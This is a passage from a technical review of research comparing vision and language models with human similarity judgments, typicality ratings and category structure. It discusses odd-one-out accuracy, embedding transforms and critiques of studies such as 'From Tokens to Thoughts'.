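| ViT-G/14 | About 3 billion labelled pictures | 53.94 | 61.18 |

The transform changes the ranking as well as the scores. CLIP scores more than five points below VGG-16, a much older network, before the transform and almost five points above it afterward. Someone who looked only at the first column could conclude that learning from text makes a network less human-like.

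The network's design made little difference when the training objective stayed the same. For example, NASNet-L is about seven percentage points more accurate than Inception-V1 at classifying ImageNet, but only about one point more accurate on the odd-one-out task before the transform (51.68% versus 50.43%).

The training objective can affect how well a model predicts human similarity judgments even when it barely affects accuracy. Muttenthaler and colleagues compared versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in their objective, the rule that scores a model's answers during training. Two of them classify ImageNet almost equally well (77.6% and 77.9%), but the first matches 45.78% of human choices in the odd-one-out task and the second matches 52.82%. The first was trained with label smoothing, which rewards a network for giving a little probability to every wrong label. This may discourage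 the network from treating some wrong labels as closer than others, and the odd-one-out task requires that kind of information. The second computes its class scores from angles between vectors, which may give it an advantage because the test also uses angles.

The training objective mattered among self-supervised networks too. SimCLR's training pushes the embeddings of different pictures apart, a step that Barlow Twins lacks. Barlow Twins predicted human similarity judgments less well than SimCLR both before and after the transform, although it classifies ImageNet slightly better.

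Larger and more varied training data usually helped. The two versions of ViT-B/16 in the table differ by about six points, both before and after the transform. But the larger ViT-L/16 did not benefit from ImageNet-21K after the transform (51.42% and 51.27%). Training on EcoSet, a dataset meant to bring networks closer to human perception, gave worse results than training on ImageNet.

ViT-G/14 learned from labels alone and did about as well as the image-text models, so training on text doesn't seem to be necessary. More data may not close the remaining gap, since the image-text models learned from between 400 million and 6.6 billion images but all scored about 60% to 61% after the transform. VICE, which infers its embedding directly from human choices, reaches about 64%, but it only covers objects that appear in those choices. Muttenthaler and colleagues suspect that large improvements will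 require additional supervision during training. Later methods such as gLocal and AligNet use human judgments to adjust representations.

Training on a large and varied collection of pictures doesn't guarantee a good match with human judgments. Diffusion models, which generate images by starting from noise and removing it step by step, are an example. In *An Analysis of Human Alignment of Latent Diffusion Models*, Linhardt, Morik and colleagues (2024) tested three versions of Stable Diffusion, which was trained on billions of pictures with text. They added noise to each THINGS picture, ran the network on it, and recorded the activity at each stage. The best stages matched 43% to 45% of human choices, about as many as self-supervised networks trained only on ImageNet. A fitted transform improved the match, but the image-text models still did better.

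When the text prompt named the object, the diffusion models' scores stayed stable under heavy noise, probably because the prompt supplied information that the noise had removed from the image. Linhardt and colleagues caution that cosine similarity and a linear transform may be poor tools for these networks, whose representations might have a more complicated structure. The low scores could therefore be partly due to these methods.

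Networks also predict human similarity judgments much better for some kinds of object than for others. Muttenthaler and colleagues sorted the triplets by the VICE dimension that best explained why people had paired two of the objects. Networks generally did well on food and animals but poorly on sports-related and royal objects. The ranking of networks also varied with the kind of object. Before the transform, image-text models were among the worst on vehicles, though they did well on animals.

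### What a successful transform shows

Transforms seem to extract information that is useful beyond odd-one-out triplets. When Muttenthaler and colleagues took transforms fitted to THINGS and applied them to their two multi-arrangement datasets, the match between models and people also improved substantially.

But the network itself may hardly use this information. Suppose that a few of the numbers CLIP computes for a picture distinguish sports equipment from everything else. A transform can enlarge those numbers until they determine the predicted similarity judgment, even if they have almost no effect on CLIP's own output. To measure that effect, researchers would have to alter the numbers inside the network and check whether its output changed.

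Peterson and colleagues tested whether weights that match human similarity also help with classification. They multiplied VGG-16's features by weights derived from the human ratings and trained a new classifier on them, using 1,740 pictures of 19 kinds of animal. The classification score fell from 0.94 to 0.89, so the weights that best matched human similarity were not the best for telling the animals apart. However, the drop is small, and some of it may come from discarding features, because the fitting method can set weights to zero.

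A low score before the transform is also weak evidence. Peterson and colleagues point out that a classifier's last step is itself a linear transformation of these features, so the features are not yet a finished representation. Plain cosine similarity uses every number in the embedding at its existing scale, whereas the classifier's last step weights and combines them. A network could therefore score badly on the odd-one-out task and still rely on human-like information when it assigns a label.

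### The dimensions behind the scores

Mahner and colleagues examined the properties that produce the overall scores. They treated VGG-16 as a participant in the THINGS experiment, but showed it 24,102 photographs, 13 for each object, whereas people had seen one per object. They then fitted VICE to the network's choices, starting with 150 dimensions and dropping those that clearly applied to fewer than five objects. Because the result depends on random starting values, they repeated the fitting 32 times and kept the most reproducible version.

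The dimensions summarise both sets of judgments well. The network's 70 dimensions account for 84% of the variation in its own similarities. The 68 human dimensions account for 91% of the variation in human judgments that any model could explain, measured on a well-sampled subset of objects.

As described earlier, most of the human dimensions concern meaning, while visual and mixed ones are much more prominent in VGG-16. To find which dimensions determine actual choices, Mahner and colleagues removed one dimension at a time, measured how much the predicted probability of each choice changed, and recorded the most influential dimension in each of 10 million triplets. In people, meaning predominated even more in these results than in the list of dimensions. In VGG-16, visual and mixed dimensions were more often the most influential.

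Some of this difference may come from the task. People were told to focus on the objects in the photographs, which probably drew their attention away from colour and background, whereas VGG-16 received no such instruction. But Mahner and colleagues also found evidence that the network's dimensions don't mean what they seem to mean. If so, the instructions can't fully explain the visual bias.

At first the network's dimensions looked sound. Heat maps showed each one responding to sensible parts of a picture. When a program generated images to score as high as possible on a dimension, the images matched the label people had given it. Changing an object's colour, shape or background mostly moved the scores in the expected direction.

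Mahner and colleagues found the problem only when they paired the network's dimensions with human ones and looked for pictures that scored high on one and low on the other. The network's animal dimension gave some animals very low scores and some cages high ones. The human string dimension picked out string-like things, but the network's also included other objects, perhaps because they were thin and curvy.

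The earlier checks could easily miss such cases, because they mostly examine what produces a high score, and the highest-scoring pictures on both dimensions looked alike. A researcher who labels part of a network by looking at its top pictures runs the same risk, because the label may fit those pictures and still be wrong about many others.

### Asking models to compare rocks

Newer models can rate similarity directly, so researchers no longer have to infer it from embeddings. In *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025) asked several language models that accept images to rate the similarity of 64,620 pairs of rock photographs from 1 to 9. The 360 photographs covered 30 geological types. In an earlier study, researchers had collected human ratings of the same pairs and arranged the rocks in an eight-dimensional space, with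 dimensions such as lightness, grain size and shininess.

Sanders and colleagues built an eight-dimensional space from each model's ratings and aligned it with the human space. They used a form of Procrustes analysis that could stretch each dimension separately, which allowed more adjustment than the standard form. They also included CLIP and an image classifier, using distances between embeddings instead of ratings.

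They then tested whether each space could predict how people sort rocks. In a separate experiment, people had learned to classify 120 of the rocks into ten categories. The prediction came from a standard psychological model in which a rock tends to go into the category whose known examples it most resembles:

$$P(J \mid i) = \frac{\left(\sum_{j \in J} s_{ij}\right)^{\gamma}}{\sum_{K}\left(\sum_{k \in K} s_{ik}\right)^{\gamma}}, \qquad s_{ij} = e^{-c\,d_{ij}}$$

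Here $P(J \mid i)$ is the probability that people put rock *i* in category *J*, and $d_{ij}$ is the distance between two rocks in the space. The similarity $s_{ij}$ follows Shepard's exponential curve, and the constant $c$ sets how quickly it falls with distance. The constant $\gamma$ sets how decisively people choose. The full model also allows for some random guessing.

| Source of the space | Average correlation with human dimensions | Correlation for red–green hue | Variation in human classification explained |
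|---|---|---|---|
| Human ratings | – | – | 83.5% |
| GPT-4o | 0.75 | 0.32 | 89.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.72 | 0.41 | 86.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.76 | 0.75 | 75.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.69 | 0.52 | 74.4% |
| CLIP (EVA02-E/14-plus) | 0.65 | 0.09 | 72.9% |
| ResNet-50 classifier | 0.54 | 0.01 | 55.0% |

GPT-4o's space matched the human one closely on some dimensions, with correlations of 0.93 for lightness and 0.91 for shininess. The correlation for red–green hue was only 0.32, but it rose to 0.80 in a ten-dimensional version of GPT-4o's space, so the ratings did contain the hue information. Qwen had the highest average correlation with the human dimensions, but its space predicted classification much less well than GPT-4o's.

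Surprisingly, GPT-4o's ratings predicted human behaviour better than human ratings did. Sanders and colleagues suggest that the model provides a less noisy version of human perception, which is plausible because most pairs had only one or two human ratings. The advantage nearly vanished (92.8% against 92.1%) when they added five more dimensions rated by people and let the weights of all the dimensions vary.

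Another possible explanation is that GPT-4o recognised the rocks. If it identified two photographs as granite, it might have rated them as more similar, even though the question was about how they looked. That would help it predict how people sort rocks into geological categories after training, without making its perception more like theirs. More human ratings per pair would test the first explanation. To test the second, researchers could ask people to learn categories that cut across the geological types, so that knowing a rock's name wouldn't help.

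## How well language models predict human similarity judgments

A language model can learn which things people find similar without seeing any of them, because people write about similar things in similar ways. Suppose that a program counts how often "lemon", "lime" and "knife" occur near three other words, with these invented results:

| | near "sour" | near "slice" | near "sharp" |
|---|---|---|---|
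| lemon | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| lime | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| knife | 0 | 3 | 4 |

If we treat each row as an embedding, the cosine similarity is 0.96 for lemon and lime, 0.48 for lime and knife, and 0.36 for lemon and knife, so knife is the odd one out. This works even if "lemon" and "lime" never occur in the same sentence, because the program compares only the words around them.

Word counts can also mislead, because "hot" and "cold" occur near many of the same words despite meaning opposite things, and writers often leave out what every reader can see. Still, language seems to convey a good deal about things a person has never perceived. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023) cites studies in which people born blind understood colour concepts much as sighted people do.

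### Judging sounds, colours and tastes from text

In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (2023), Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues asked GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate the similarity of things presented only as text. They gave colours as hex codes, for example, such as #FF0000 for red. Each prompt explained the scale, listed three pairs with human ratings as examples, and left the rating for a new pair blank. The researchers averaged ten answers per pair from each model and correlated the averages with human data.

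GPT-4's ratings correlated with people's at 0.92 for pitch, and the best model correlations for loudness and colour were also high. Agreement was lower for consonants (0.57 for GPT-4), taste (0.54 for GPT-3.5) and the timbre of musical instruments (0.42 for GPT-3.5). The lower score for consonants partly reflects noise in the human data. Two halves of the human ratings correlated with each other at 0.90 for pitch but only 0.46 for consonants. A model's correlation with people can exceed the correlation between the two halves because both halves contain human noise.

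The models also reproduced some of the structure of human hearing. Western listeners usually find two notes less alike the further apart they are, but notes exactly an octave apart sound especially similar. The models' ratings showed the same jump at the octave, and GPT-4 mentioned octaves and frequency ratios when asked to explain its ratings of pitch. Much writing about music discusses octaves, so a model could apply what it has read without having anything like hearing. The result is better evidence about how much of human perception people have put into writing, which is how Marjieh and colleagues interpret it.

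Memorisation could explain some of the agreement, because four of the six human datasets came from earlier publications and may have been in the models' training data. The pitch and consonant data were new, so those results are the most trustworthy.

In another experiment, the researchers asked people and models to name 330 colours by choosing from a list of 15 names. Russian has separate basic words for dark blue and light blue, and GPT-4 also made this distinction when prompted in Russian. It used the dark-blue word for 18 colours and the light-blue word for 33, while Russian speakers used them for 29 and 26. In English, GPT-4 chose "turquoise" for 46 colours, but people chose it for only 15.

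### Predicting image similarity from descriptions

If text contains so much of what people perceive, a description of a picture might predict similarity judgments better than the picture itself. Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Human Similarity Judgments Using Large Language Models*, tested this on the six sets of photographs that Peterson and colleagues had used with VGG-16. They took a short label for each photograph, such as "red onion", and asked 328 people to write captions, collecting about 15 per photograph. They turned the labels into word embeddings and the captions into embeddings from BERT, an early language model. Then they reweighted the numbers in each embedding, as Peterson and colleagues had done:

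| Basis of the prediction | R² before reweighting | R² after, on new pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the labels are identical | 0.31 | – |
| Label embeddings | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Caption embeddings | 0.23 | 0.46 |
| Labels and captions together | – | 0.66 |
| VGG-16 image features | 0.37 | 0.49 |

Whether two pictures had the same label predicted human similarity ratings almost as well as VGG-16's unadjusted features, and better for automobiles (0.69 versus 0.51). After reweighting, the label embeddings clearly beat the image features, but the caption embeddings alone did not. The label embeddings also drew on ConceptNet, a database of common-sense facts about how concepts relate, which gave them an advantage that ordinary text doesn't provide.

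Text did better more consistently in a broader comparison. *Words are all you need?* (Marjieh, van Rijn and colleagues, 2022) tested 611 networks on pictures, recordings of emotional speech and videos of human activities. Predictions based on people's captions and tags were generally more accurate than those based on the networks. Combining the two worked best, so each must have contained information that the other lacked. However, captions written by a program gave poor results.

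Automatic captions have since improved. Bavaresco, Klarić and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception*, used data from people who had arranged 100 photographs by similarity. Five image-reading models wrote captions for the photographs, and five language models trained only on text turned those captions into embeddings. The best combinations of captioning model and language model matched the human arrangements better than any of the image features tested, including those from CLIP and self-supervised networks. One combination came close to the estimated human ceiling.

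The choice of language model mattered a great deal. Models with extra training in comparing the meanings of texts did better than models trained only to predict words. Machine-written captions did better than one caption per picture written by an online worker. The image networks were older designs, so a newer vision model might narrow the gap.

A caption leaves out most of a picture and keeps what the writer considered worth mentioning, which is often the information that matters for similarity. Someone who writes "a freight train in the countryside" has left out the exact shade of the sky. The success of captions therefore fits Mahner and colleagues' finding that dimensions of meaning dominate people's odd-one-out choices. It doesn't show that people judge pictures by describing them to themselves, and the information in a caption still came from a person or model that had processed the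 picture.

### Odd-one-out choices from language models

In a 2025 study in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Du and colleagues gave language models the odd-one-out task. According to *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026), Du's team analysed 4.7 million choices about the 1,854 THINGS objects. They compared people's choices with those of ChatGPT-3.5, which accepts only text, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which also accepts images. They used the SPoSE method to derive one 66-dimensional embedding from people's choices and one from each model's choices.

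The models' dimensions were easy to interpret. Some were categories, such as animals, and others were visual, such as fine-grained patterns. Ramidi and Scharp describe the match with the human embedding as strong. Judging objects is a more demanding test than Marjieh and colleagues' ratings of pitch or colour, because objects can be alike in many more ways than notes can.

The matching number of dimensions is weak evidence that the models agree with people, and dimensions with readable labels can still differ from human ones, as they did for VGG-16. Both models are also several generations old, so we can infer little from the result about how well current models would do.

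### Weaker agreement on the senses and movement

Agreement on overall similarity could still leave gaps in what models know about particular properties. Xu and colleagues looked for such gaps by asking GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate 4,442 words on 18 scales for which human ratings already existed. Some scales concerned emotion, size or how easy a thing is to picture. Others concerned how much people experience a thing through each sense, or through actions of each part of the body. These are some of the correlations with human ratings:

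| Scale | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Median of the non-sensorimotor scales | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Median of the sensory and motor scales | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| How easy the thing is to imagine | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| Experience through sight | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| Action with the foot or leg | 0.38 | 0.58 |

Both models scored above 0.90 on whether a word refers to something good or bad. They scored lower on the senses and movement, as we would expect if people learn those properties mainly through their bodies.

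People also disagree on some of these scales, which makes the gap look larger than it is. Xu and colleagues compared single runs of GPT-4 with individual people. GPT-4 agreed with a person about as well as two people agreed with each other on sight, touch, taste, internal sensations and actions of the hand or arm. It agreed less well with people on hearing, smell and actions of other parts of the body.

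Xu and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 partly because it had also learned from images. Its gains tended to be largest on the scales that were most closely linked to sight in human ratings (a correlation of 0.77 across the scales). But the two models differ in many other ways, and in experiments on sensory judgments, Marjieh and colleagues found that GPT-4's advantage over the other models was about the same for colour as for pitch, taste and consonants. This suggests that better training on text was responsible.

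More recent results show that models can make large gains of this kind without images. In a study of abstract concepts, Chlapanis and colleagues asked 21 models to rate how strongly 751 nouns relate to 14 properties, five of them sensory. One of the models, Llama 3.1, learned only from text. On the sensory properties, its version with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) had an average correlation with people of −0.16, while the version with 70 billion reached 0.73. Learning from images may still help, but a larger model can evidently get much of this information from text.

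By 2026 the weakness on the senses had shrunk considerably. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored between 0.84 and 0.89 on the sensory properties, but only 0.39, 0.43 and 0.12 on movement. The much smaller Gemma 3 12B reached 0.69 on movement, so the larger models' low scores may come from how they interpret the question rather than from ignorance about what moves. There is some evidence that a difference on the senses remains. In *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025), even the larger GPT models' ratings differed from people's by more than people's differed from one another.

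### Why ratings and free lists give different results

Chlapanis and colleagues tested 21 models and found a best correlation of 0.76 for ratings. When the same models freely listed properties of abstract nouns, the best correlation was only 0.37, while the human ceiling was about 0.97.

In the listing task, each model gave four properties, situations or associations for each of 293 nouns, and repeated the whole list ten times. Another language model sorted the answers into four types, such as inner states and emotion, to get the percentage of each noun's answers that fell into each type. Chlapanis and colleagues correlated the model's percentages with people's across the nouns, one type at a time, and averaged the four correlations. Using a language model to sort the answers seems to have made little difference, since sorting three models' answers by hand changed the average correlation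 by only about 0.01.

An invented example shows how one model can do well at rating and badly at listing:

| Noun | Emotion rating, people | Emotion rating, model | Listed properties about emotion, people | Listed properties about emotion, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mercy | 6 | 7 | 50% | 0% |
| justice | 4 | 5 | 25% | 25% |
| theory | 2 | 3 | 0% | 0% |

The ratings correlate perfectly, while the lists have a correlation of zero. The model rates "mercy" as highly emotional, but its four listed answers are about other things, such as courts and religion. A rating scale makes the model consider emotion for every noun, whereas in a free list it may mention other things instead.

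The low scores mean that models bring up emotion, social life or the senses for different nouns than people do. A model that gave exactly half as many emotional answers as people for every noun would still have a perfect correlation, so mentioning emotion less often wouldn't lower the score by itself.

Chlapanis and colleagues also found signs that the missing information is present while a model writes its list. They examined two Gemma 3 models just before the models began listing properties, using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into simpler parts called features. For most of the rated properties, the best-matching feature had a correlation of between 0.6 and 0.8 with human ratings. These figures are probably somewhat too high because the best match was picked from many candidates. When they strengthened a feature linked to social content, the model listed more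 social properties, but this didn't close the gap with people.

The size of the gap depends on what counts as the human ceiling. The figure of 0.97 describes how well the averages of two whole groups of people would agree, and averaging removes most of the differences between individuals. One person's list would match a group much less well. The Spearman–Brown formula, which the researchers used for their ceilings, makes a rough estimate possible:

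$$r_N = \frac{N r_1}{1 + (N-1)\,r_1}$$

where $r_1$ is the correlation between the lists of two individuals and $r_N$ is the correlation between the averages of two groups of *N* people. Their other listing experiment had about 30 people per word and a ceiling of 0.91, which makes $r_1$ about 0.25. One person's list would then correlate with the group average at about $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.91} \approx 0.48$. The best model in that experiment scored about 0.33, which is below a typical person but not nearly as far below as the ceiling suggests. Which comparison is fairer depends on whether we expect a model to answer like one person or like the average of many.

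The ceiling for the rating task is also uncertain, because Chlapanis and colleagues put it at about 0.89 in their main results but about 0.78 in their appendix. If the lower figure is right, the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, almost reached it.

The paper concludes that the gap between models and people in free listing is specific to abstract concepts, but its data only partly support this. On concrete words, models' correlations with people ranged from 0.29 to 0.53, which is better than on abstract words but still far below the ceiling of more than 0.9. The gap therefore seems to extend to words for things that people can see and touch.

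### Comparing pairs of words and pictures

Li, Groos and Bent (2026), in *Aligned Machine*, introduced the Human-Aligned Similarity Benchmark, which tests embedding models, the kind search engines use to find relevant documents. Participants see two pairs of items, which may be words, pictures or a mixture, and pick the more similar pair. For each model, the researchers computed the cosine similarity of each pair and checked whether the pair people chose scored higher. Random guessing would match people's choices half the time.

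The benchmark's initial version contains 2,875 choices from 115 people. Seven text-only models, tested only on words, agreed with people on 57% to 69% of comparisons. Five models that handle both text and images agreed on 52% to 57% overall. They did best when comparing pictures (about 59% to 64%) and worst when comparing words, where some fell below 50%. Li and colleagues suggest that training a model to place pictures and text in the same space may leave it with less capacity for fine distinctions between words.

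Much of the difference between these low scores and the correlation of 0.92 for pitch probably comes from the questions. Li and colleagues formed their pairs by shuffling a list of words, so a participant might have to decide whether a hammer is more like a cloud than a violin is like soup. On the 161 comparisons that exactly two people answered, the two agreed 52.8% of the time, barely more than chance.

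Most of the comparisons with so few answers probably mixed words and pictures, because the benchmark has 672 mixed comparisons and only 100 each for words and for pictures. The models that handle both agreed with people on 52% to 56% of the mixed comparisons, but another person might not have done much better. People answered each word comparison about nine times on average, which makes the scores on words more informative. But without an estimate of the human ceiling for those comparisons, it isn't clear how far below people the best model's 69% is. Li and colleagues plan to give every participant the same small set of comparisons in the next version, which would make it easier to separate careless answers from real differences of opinion.

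## Category boundaries and typicality

People treat some members of a category as better examples than others. In the 1970s, the psychologist Eleanor Rosch collected ratings of this *typicality* for hundreds of everyday words. People rated an orange a very good example of a fruit and a squash a much poorer one. In 1978, Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg reported that many categories also have unclear boundaries. In their data, a dress is a typical piece of clothing and a band-aid is much less typical.

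Typicality is different from membership. A penguin is a poor example of a bird but definitely a bird, whereas it's hard to say whether a band-aid is clothing. A model could therefore put every bird in the right category and still treat penguins and robins as equally typical.

### Prototypes, exemplars and convex regions

According to *prototype theory*, which grew out of Rosch's research, people store a summary of the properties that members of a category often share, and compare new things with that summary. According to *exemplar* theories, people instead remember individual examples and compare a new thing with all of them. The formula that Sanders and colleagues used to predict how people sort rocks is an exemplar model.

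Prototype and exemplar accounts can disagree about what is typical. Suppose someone has seen only 14-centimetre teaspoons and 30-centimetre wooden spoons, in equal numbers, and that only length matters. On a prototype account, a new 22-centimetre spoon is the most typical, because that is the average length. On an exemplar account, it is less typical than another 14-centimetre teaspoon, because it doesn't closely resemble any spoon the person has seen.

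The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors proposed that natural concepts occupy *convex* regions of a psychological space. A region is convex if everything between any two of its points also belongs to it, so if two shades are both red, every shade between them is red too. He argued that convexity makes concepts easier to generalise and communicate. Assigning each thing to its nearest prototype always produces convex regions, because the boundary between any two prototypes is straight. Exemplars can produce regions that aren't convex. For example, if the person's forks are all 22 centimetres long and some spoons are shorter and others longer, the spoons don't form a convex region in length alone.

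*Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks* (Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues, 2024) tested whether vision networks with more convex categories also match human similarity judgments better. The researchers used pictures from the 27 broad categories of THINGS and linked each picture to its ten nearest neighbours in the network's embedding space. Then they found the shortest path along these links between each pair of pictures in the same category. A category's convexity score is the average share of pictures on these paths that belong to the category. A path from a dog to a horse that passes through a sofa lowers the score for animals.

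In the first half of the networks' layers, convexity and odd-one-out accuracy rose together. This is weak evidence of a connection, because many things improve as a network processes a picture and so correlate with one another. In the late layers of networks fine-tuned to classify ImageNet, the correlation was strongly negative.

Changing either convexity or odd-one-out accuracy and measuring the other is more informative. A linear transform fitted to human choices raised odd-one-out accuracy in the last layer of six pretrained networks by an average of 13.7 percentage points, and convexity by 3.1 points. Fine-tuning the same networks raised convexity by 26.9 points but accuracy by only 0.6, with changes in accuracy ranging from a loss of 7.4 points to a gain of 10.0. A network can evidently form well-separated categories without relating them to each other as people do, like the ViT-L classifier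 described at the start.

### Do a language model's clusters match human categories?

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, LeCun and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 40 models with the data from Rosch and from McCloskey and Glucksberg, which contain 1,049 items in 34 categories. The models ranged from old word embeddings to language models with 72 billion parameters. For each item, the researchers took the model's *input embedding*, which is the same in every context, and its internal activity at each layer when the item appeared in a short sentence such as "This is a robin."

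They grouped the items with *k-means*, a standard clustering method. It starts with K centres, assigns each item to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its items, and repeats until the groups settle. K was the number of human categories, so only the boundaries could differ. The measure of agreement was *adjusted mutual information* (AMI), which in a common version is

$$\text{AMI}(U,V) = \frac{I(U;V) - E[I]}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(H(U)+H(V)\right) - E[I]}$$

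Here $I(U;V)$ is how much information an item's cluster gives about its human category, $E[I]$ is the amount expected by chance, and $H$ is the information needed to specify a cluster or category. Random clusters score about 0, and a perfect match scores 1.

The models reached an AMI of about 0.55, so their groups resembled human categories but were far from identical to them. Input embeddings scored lower, although the paper is inconsistent about how much lower. The main text gives a score of about 0.45, while the detailed results for individual models never exceed 0.29.

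Some of the remaining disagreement may come from fuzzy category boundaries. Squash counts as a fruit in Rosch's data, so a model that grouped it with vegetables would lose points, even though many people would group it that way too. Rosch's 1973 data include "bat" as a poor example of a bird.

A model doesn't need to be very advanced to recover these broad groups. Word2Vec and GloVe, two older sets of word embeddings, did about as well as the best layers of recent language models. Shani and colleagues also examined 57 copies of the language model OLMo-7B, saved at different stages of its training. The model reached about 80% of its final agreement with human categories in the first fifth of the training steps.

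### Measuring typicality with embeddings

To test typicality, Shani and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between each item and its category, then correlated the results with people's ratings. If a model represented typicality as people do, "robin" would be closer to "bird" than "penguin" would. For most of the language models, the correlations were below 0.2. These are some of the results for the 552 items in Rosch's 1975 data:

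| Model | Input embeddings | Layer that clusters best |
|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 0.35 | – |
| GloVe | 0.33 | – |
| CLIP, text part | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| BERT-large | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Phi-2 | 0.04 | 0.14 |

The results for these 552 items don't clearly support Shani and colleagues' conclusion that the layers which best separate categories preserve typicality less well. The correlation was lower in the best clustering layer for 15 of the 30 models with both figures, but higher for 13. The pattern is clearer in Rosch's 1973 data, but those contain only 48 items, so the correlations are noisy.

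The paper is unclear about what the correlations measure. Its main text describes the cosine as similarity to the category's name, but its results captions describe it as similarity to the average of the category's members. The captions also state that higher human scores mean *less* typical. If so, the positive correlations would count against the models, but the researchers presumably reversed the scores before computing the correlations.

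Similarity to the category's name would be a questionable test of typicality. Writers use "furniture" in sentences about shops and moving house and "chair" in sentences about sitting, so the two words can have different embeddings even though a chair is a typical piece of furniture. Similarity to the average member avoids this problem but assumes a prototype account. A model that represented categories by their examples, as with the two kinds of spoon, could do badly on that test.

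Input embeddings pose another problem because many language models split words into pieces. Llama models split each item into 2.19 pieces on average, and the researchers averaged the embeddings of these pieces, each of which may also occur in many unrelated words. BERT uses only 1.65 pieces per item, which may help explain its better score. But Gemma models also use 1.65 and still score low, so the number of pieces can't be the full explanation.

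### Asking about typicality in sentences

Researchers can also measure typicality using the probability a model assigns to a sentence such as "football is a sport". *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (Pedrotti, Rambelli and colleagues, 2025) reports that Misra and colleagues did this in 2021 and found correlations of 0.24 to 0.41 with human ratings. It also cites a 2024 study by Heyman and Heyman, in which ChatGPT rated typicality directly and its ratings were about as good as those of human participants (0.60 to 0.64). The studies used different models and items, so the method may not explain the whole difference. Still, the results suggest that tests using only embeddings can underestimate how much information about typicality models contain.

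Pedrotti and colleagues studied more specific kinds, such as breeds of dog. They asked 365 Italian speakers to list kinds of 187 everyday things and gave eight models the same task. For each kind, they calculated its *availability*, or how readily people produced it, based on how many people listed it and how early. Availability is a reasonable substitute for typicality, since typical members of a category usually come to mind more easily.

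The models' five most available answers had little overlap with people's five. The best model, Nemo-12B, matched 24% of them. It did better for dogs, matching the labrador, the German shepherd and the golden retriever. People also named the dachshund and the chihuahua, while the model named the beagle and the Siberian husky. It's hard to know how low 24% is without a figure for how much two groups of Italians would overlap. Pedrotti and colleagues also counted only exact matches, so a plural would not match its singular.

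Some of the models' answers weren't established kinds. Llama 3.1 70B produced combinations such as "hallway dresser" and "white Scotch fir", apparently by extending the pattern of real names. About 18% of its answers never appeared in a large collection of Italian text. But it also listed 26 real kinds of orchid, compared with five from people, so a mismatch can mean the model has more knowledge than the participants.

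For the typicality test, Pedrotti and colleagues compared the most and least available kinds of each thing. They gave each model two sentences of the form "X is a type of Y" and counted it correct if it assigned a higher probability to the sentence with the more available kind. Guessing would give 50%. Llama 3.1 70B was correct for 59% of the pairs with similar availability and 70% of the pairs with a large difference. Most other models scored close to 50% on the similar pairs, and several scored below it.

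A model may assign one of these sentences a higher probability simply because its words are common. People also tend to think of common words first, so some of the agreement between models and people could come from familiarity instead of typicality. A fairer test would compare kinds with equally common names.

The models were much better at recognising membership. When given up to ten of the kinds that people had listed, they picked the right everyday category out of 187 in 84% to 98% of cases. The names often made the answer easy to guess, though. For example, the Italian for "Christmas tree" contains the word for "fir".

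### Do models compress categories more than people do?

The main claim of *From Tokens to Thoughts* is that models compress concepts more efficiently than people, who keep richer but less economical categories. The evidence is a score that adds two costs:

$$\mathcal{L} = \underbrace{\log_2|X| - \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_c |C_c|\log_2|C_c|}_{\text{complexity}} + \beta\,\underbrace{\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_c |C_c|\,\sigma_c^2}_{\text{distortion}}$$

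Here $|X|$ is the number of items, $|C_c|$ is the number in cluster *c*, and $\sigma_c^2$ is their average squared distance from the cluster's centre. Complexity is how many bits of information the clusters carry about individual items. It is zero if everything is in one cluster and highest if every item has its own. Distortion is the detail lost by treating the items in a cluster as the same. The weight $\beta$ was 1 in the main comparison. A lower total means more efficient compression.

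Suppose that a model's embeddings have just one number, which is 0 for robin, 3 for penguin, 4 for trout and 5 for salmon. Grouping them into birds and fish gives a complexity of $2 - (2\cdot1 + 2\cdot1)/4 = 1$ bit. The birds' centre is 1.5, so their average squared distance from it is 2.25, and the figure for the fish is 0.25. The distortion is the average of the two, 1.25. Other groupings give different totals:

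| Grouping | Complexity | Distortion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four together | 0 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| Birds and fish | 1.00 | 1.25 | 2.25 |
| Four separate items | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Robin alone, penguin with the fish | 0.81 | 0.50 | 1.31 |

The last grouping is the one k-means would find for two clusters. It scores better than the human grouping because this model, unlike people, represents penguins as similar to fish. The better score therefore doesn't show that people compress less efficiently.

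The same problem affects the real comparison if Shani and colleagues scored the human categories in the models' embeddings. K-means looks for the clusters with the least distortion for a given K, so any other grouping of the same embeddings will almost always have more distortion. Complexity depends only on cluster sizes and is highest when they are equal. But the sizes of the human categories partly reflect how many items the original researchers chose for each.

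The paper doesn't explicitly state which embeddings it used for the human categories. The classic data contain categories and ratings but no human embeddings, so a model's embeddings seem the most likely choice. Using different embeddings for the human categories wouldn't solve the problem, because distortion depends on the embeddings' scale. Doubling every number in an embedding quadruples the distortion but leaves the complexity unchanged.

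In either case, the result doesn't show that models compress more efficiently than people. If researchers ran k-means on embeddings derived from human judgments, such as SPoSE's, and scored a model's clusters on those same embeddings, people would almost certainly appear more efficient.

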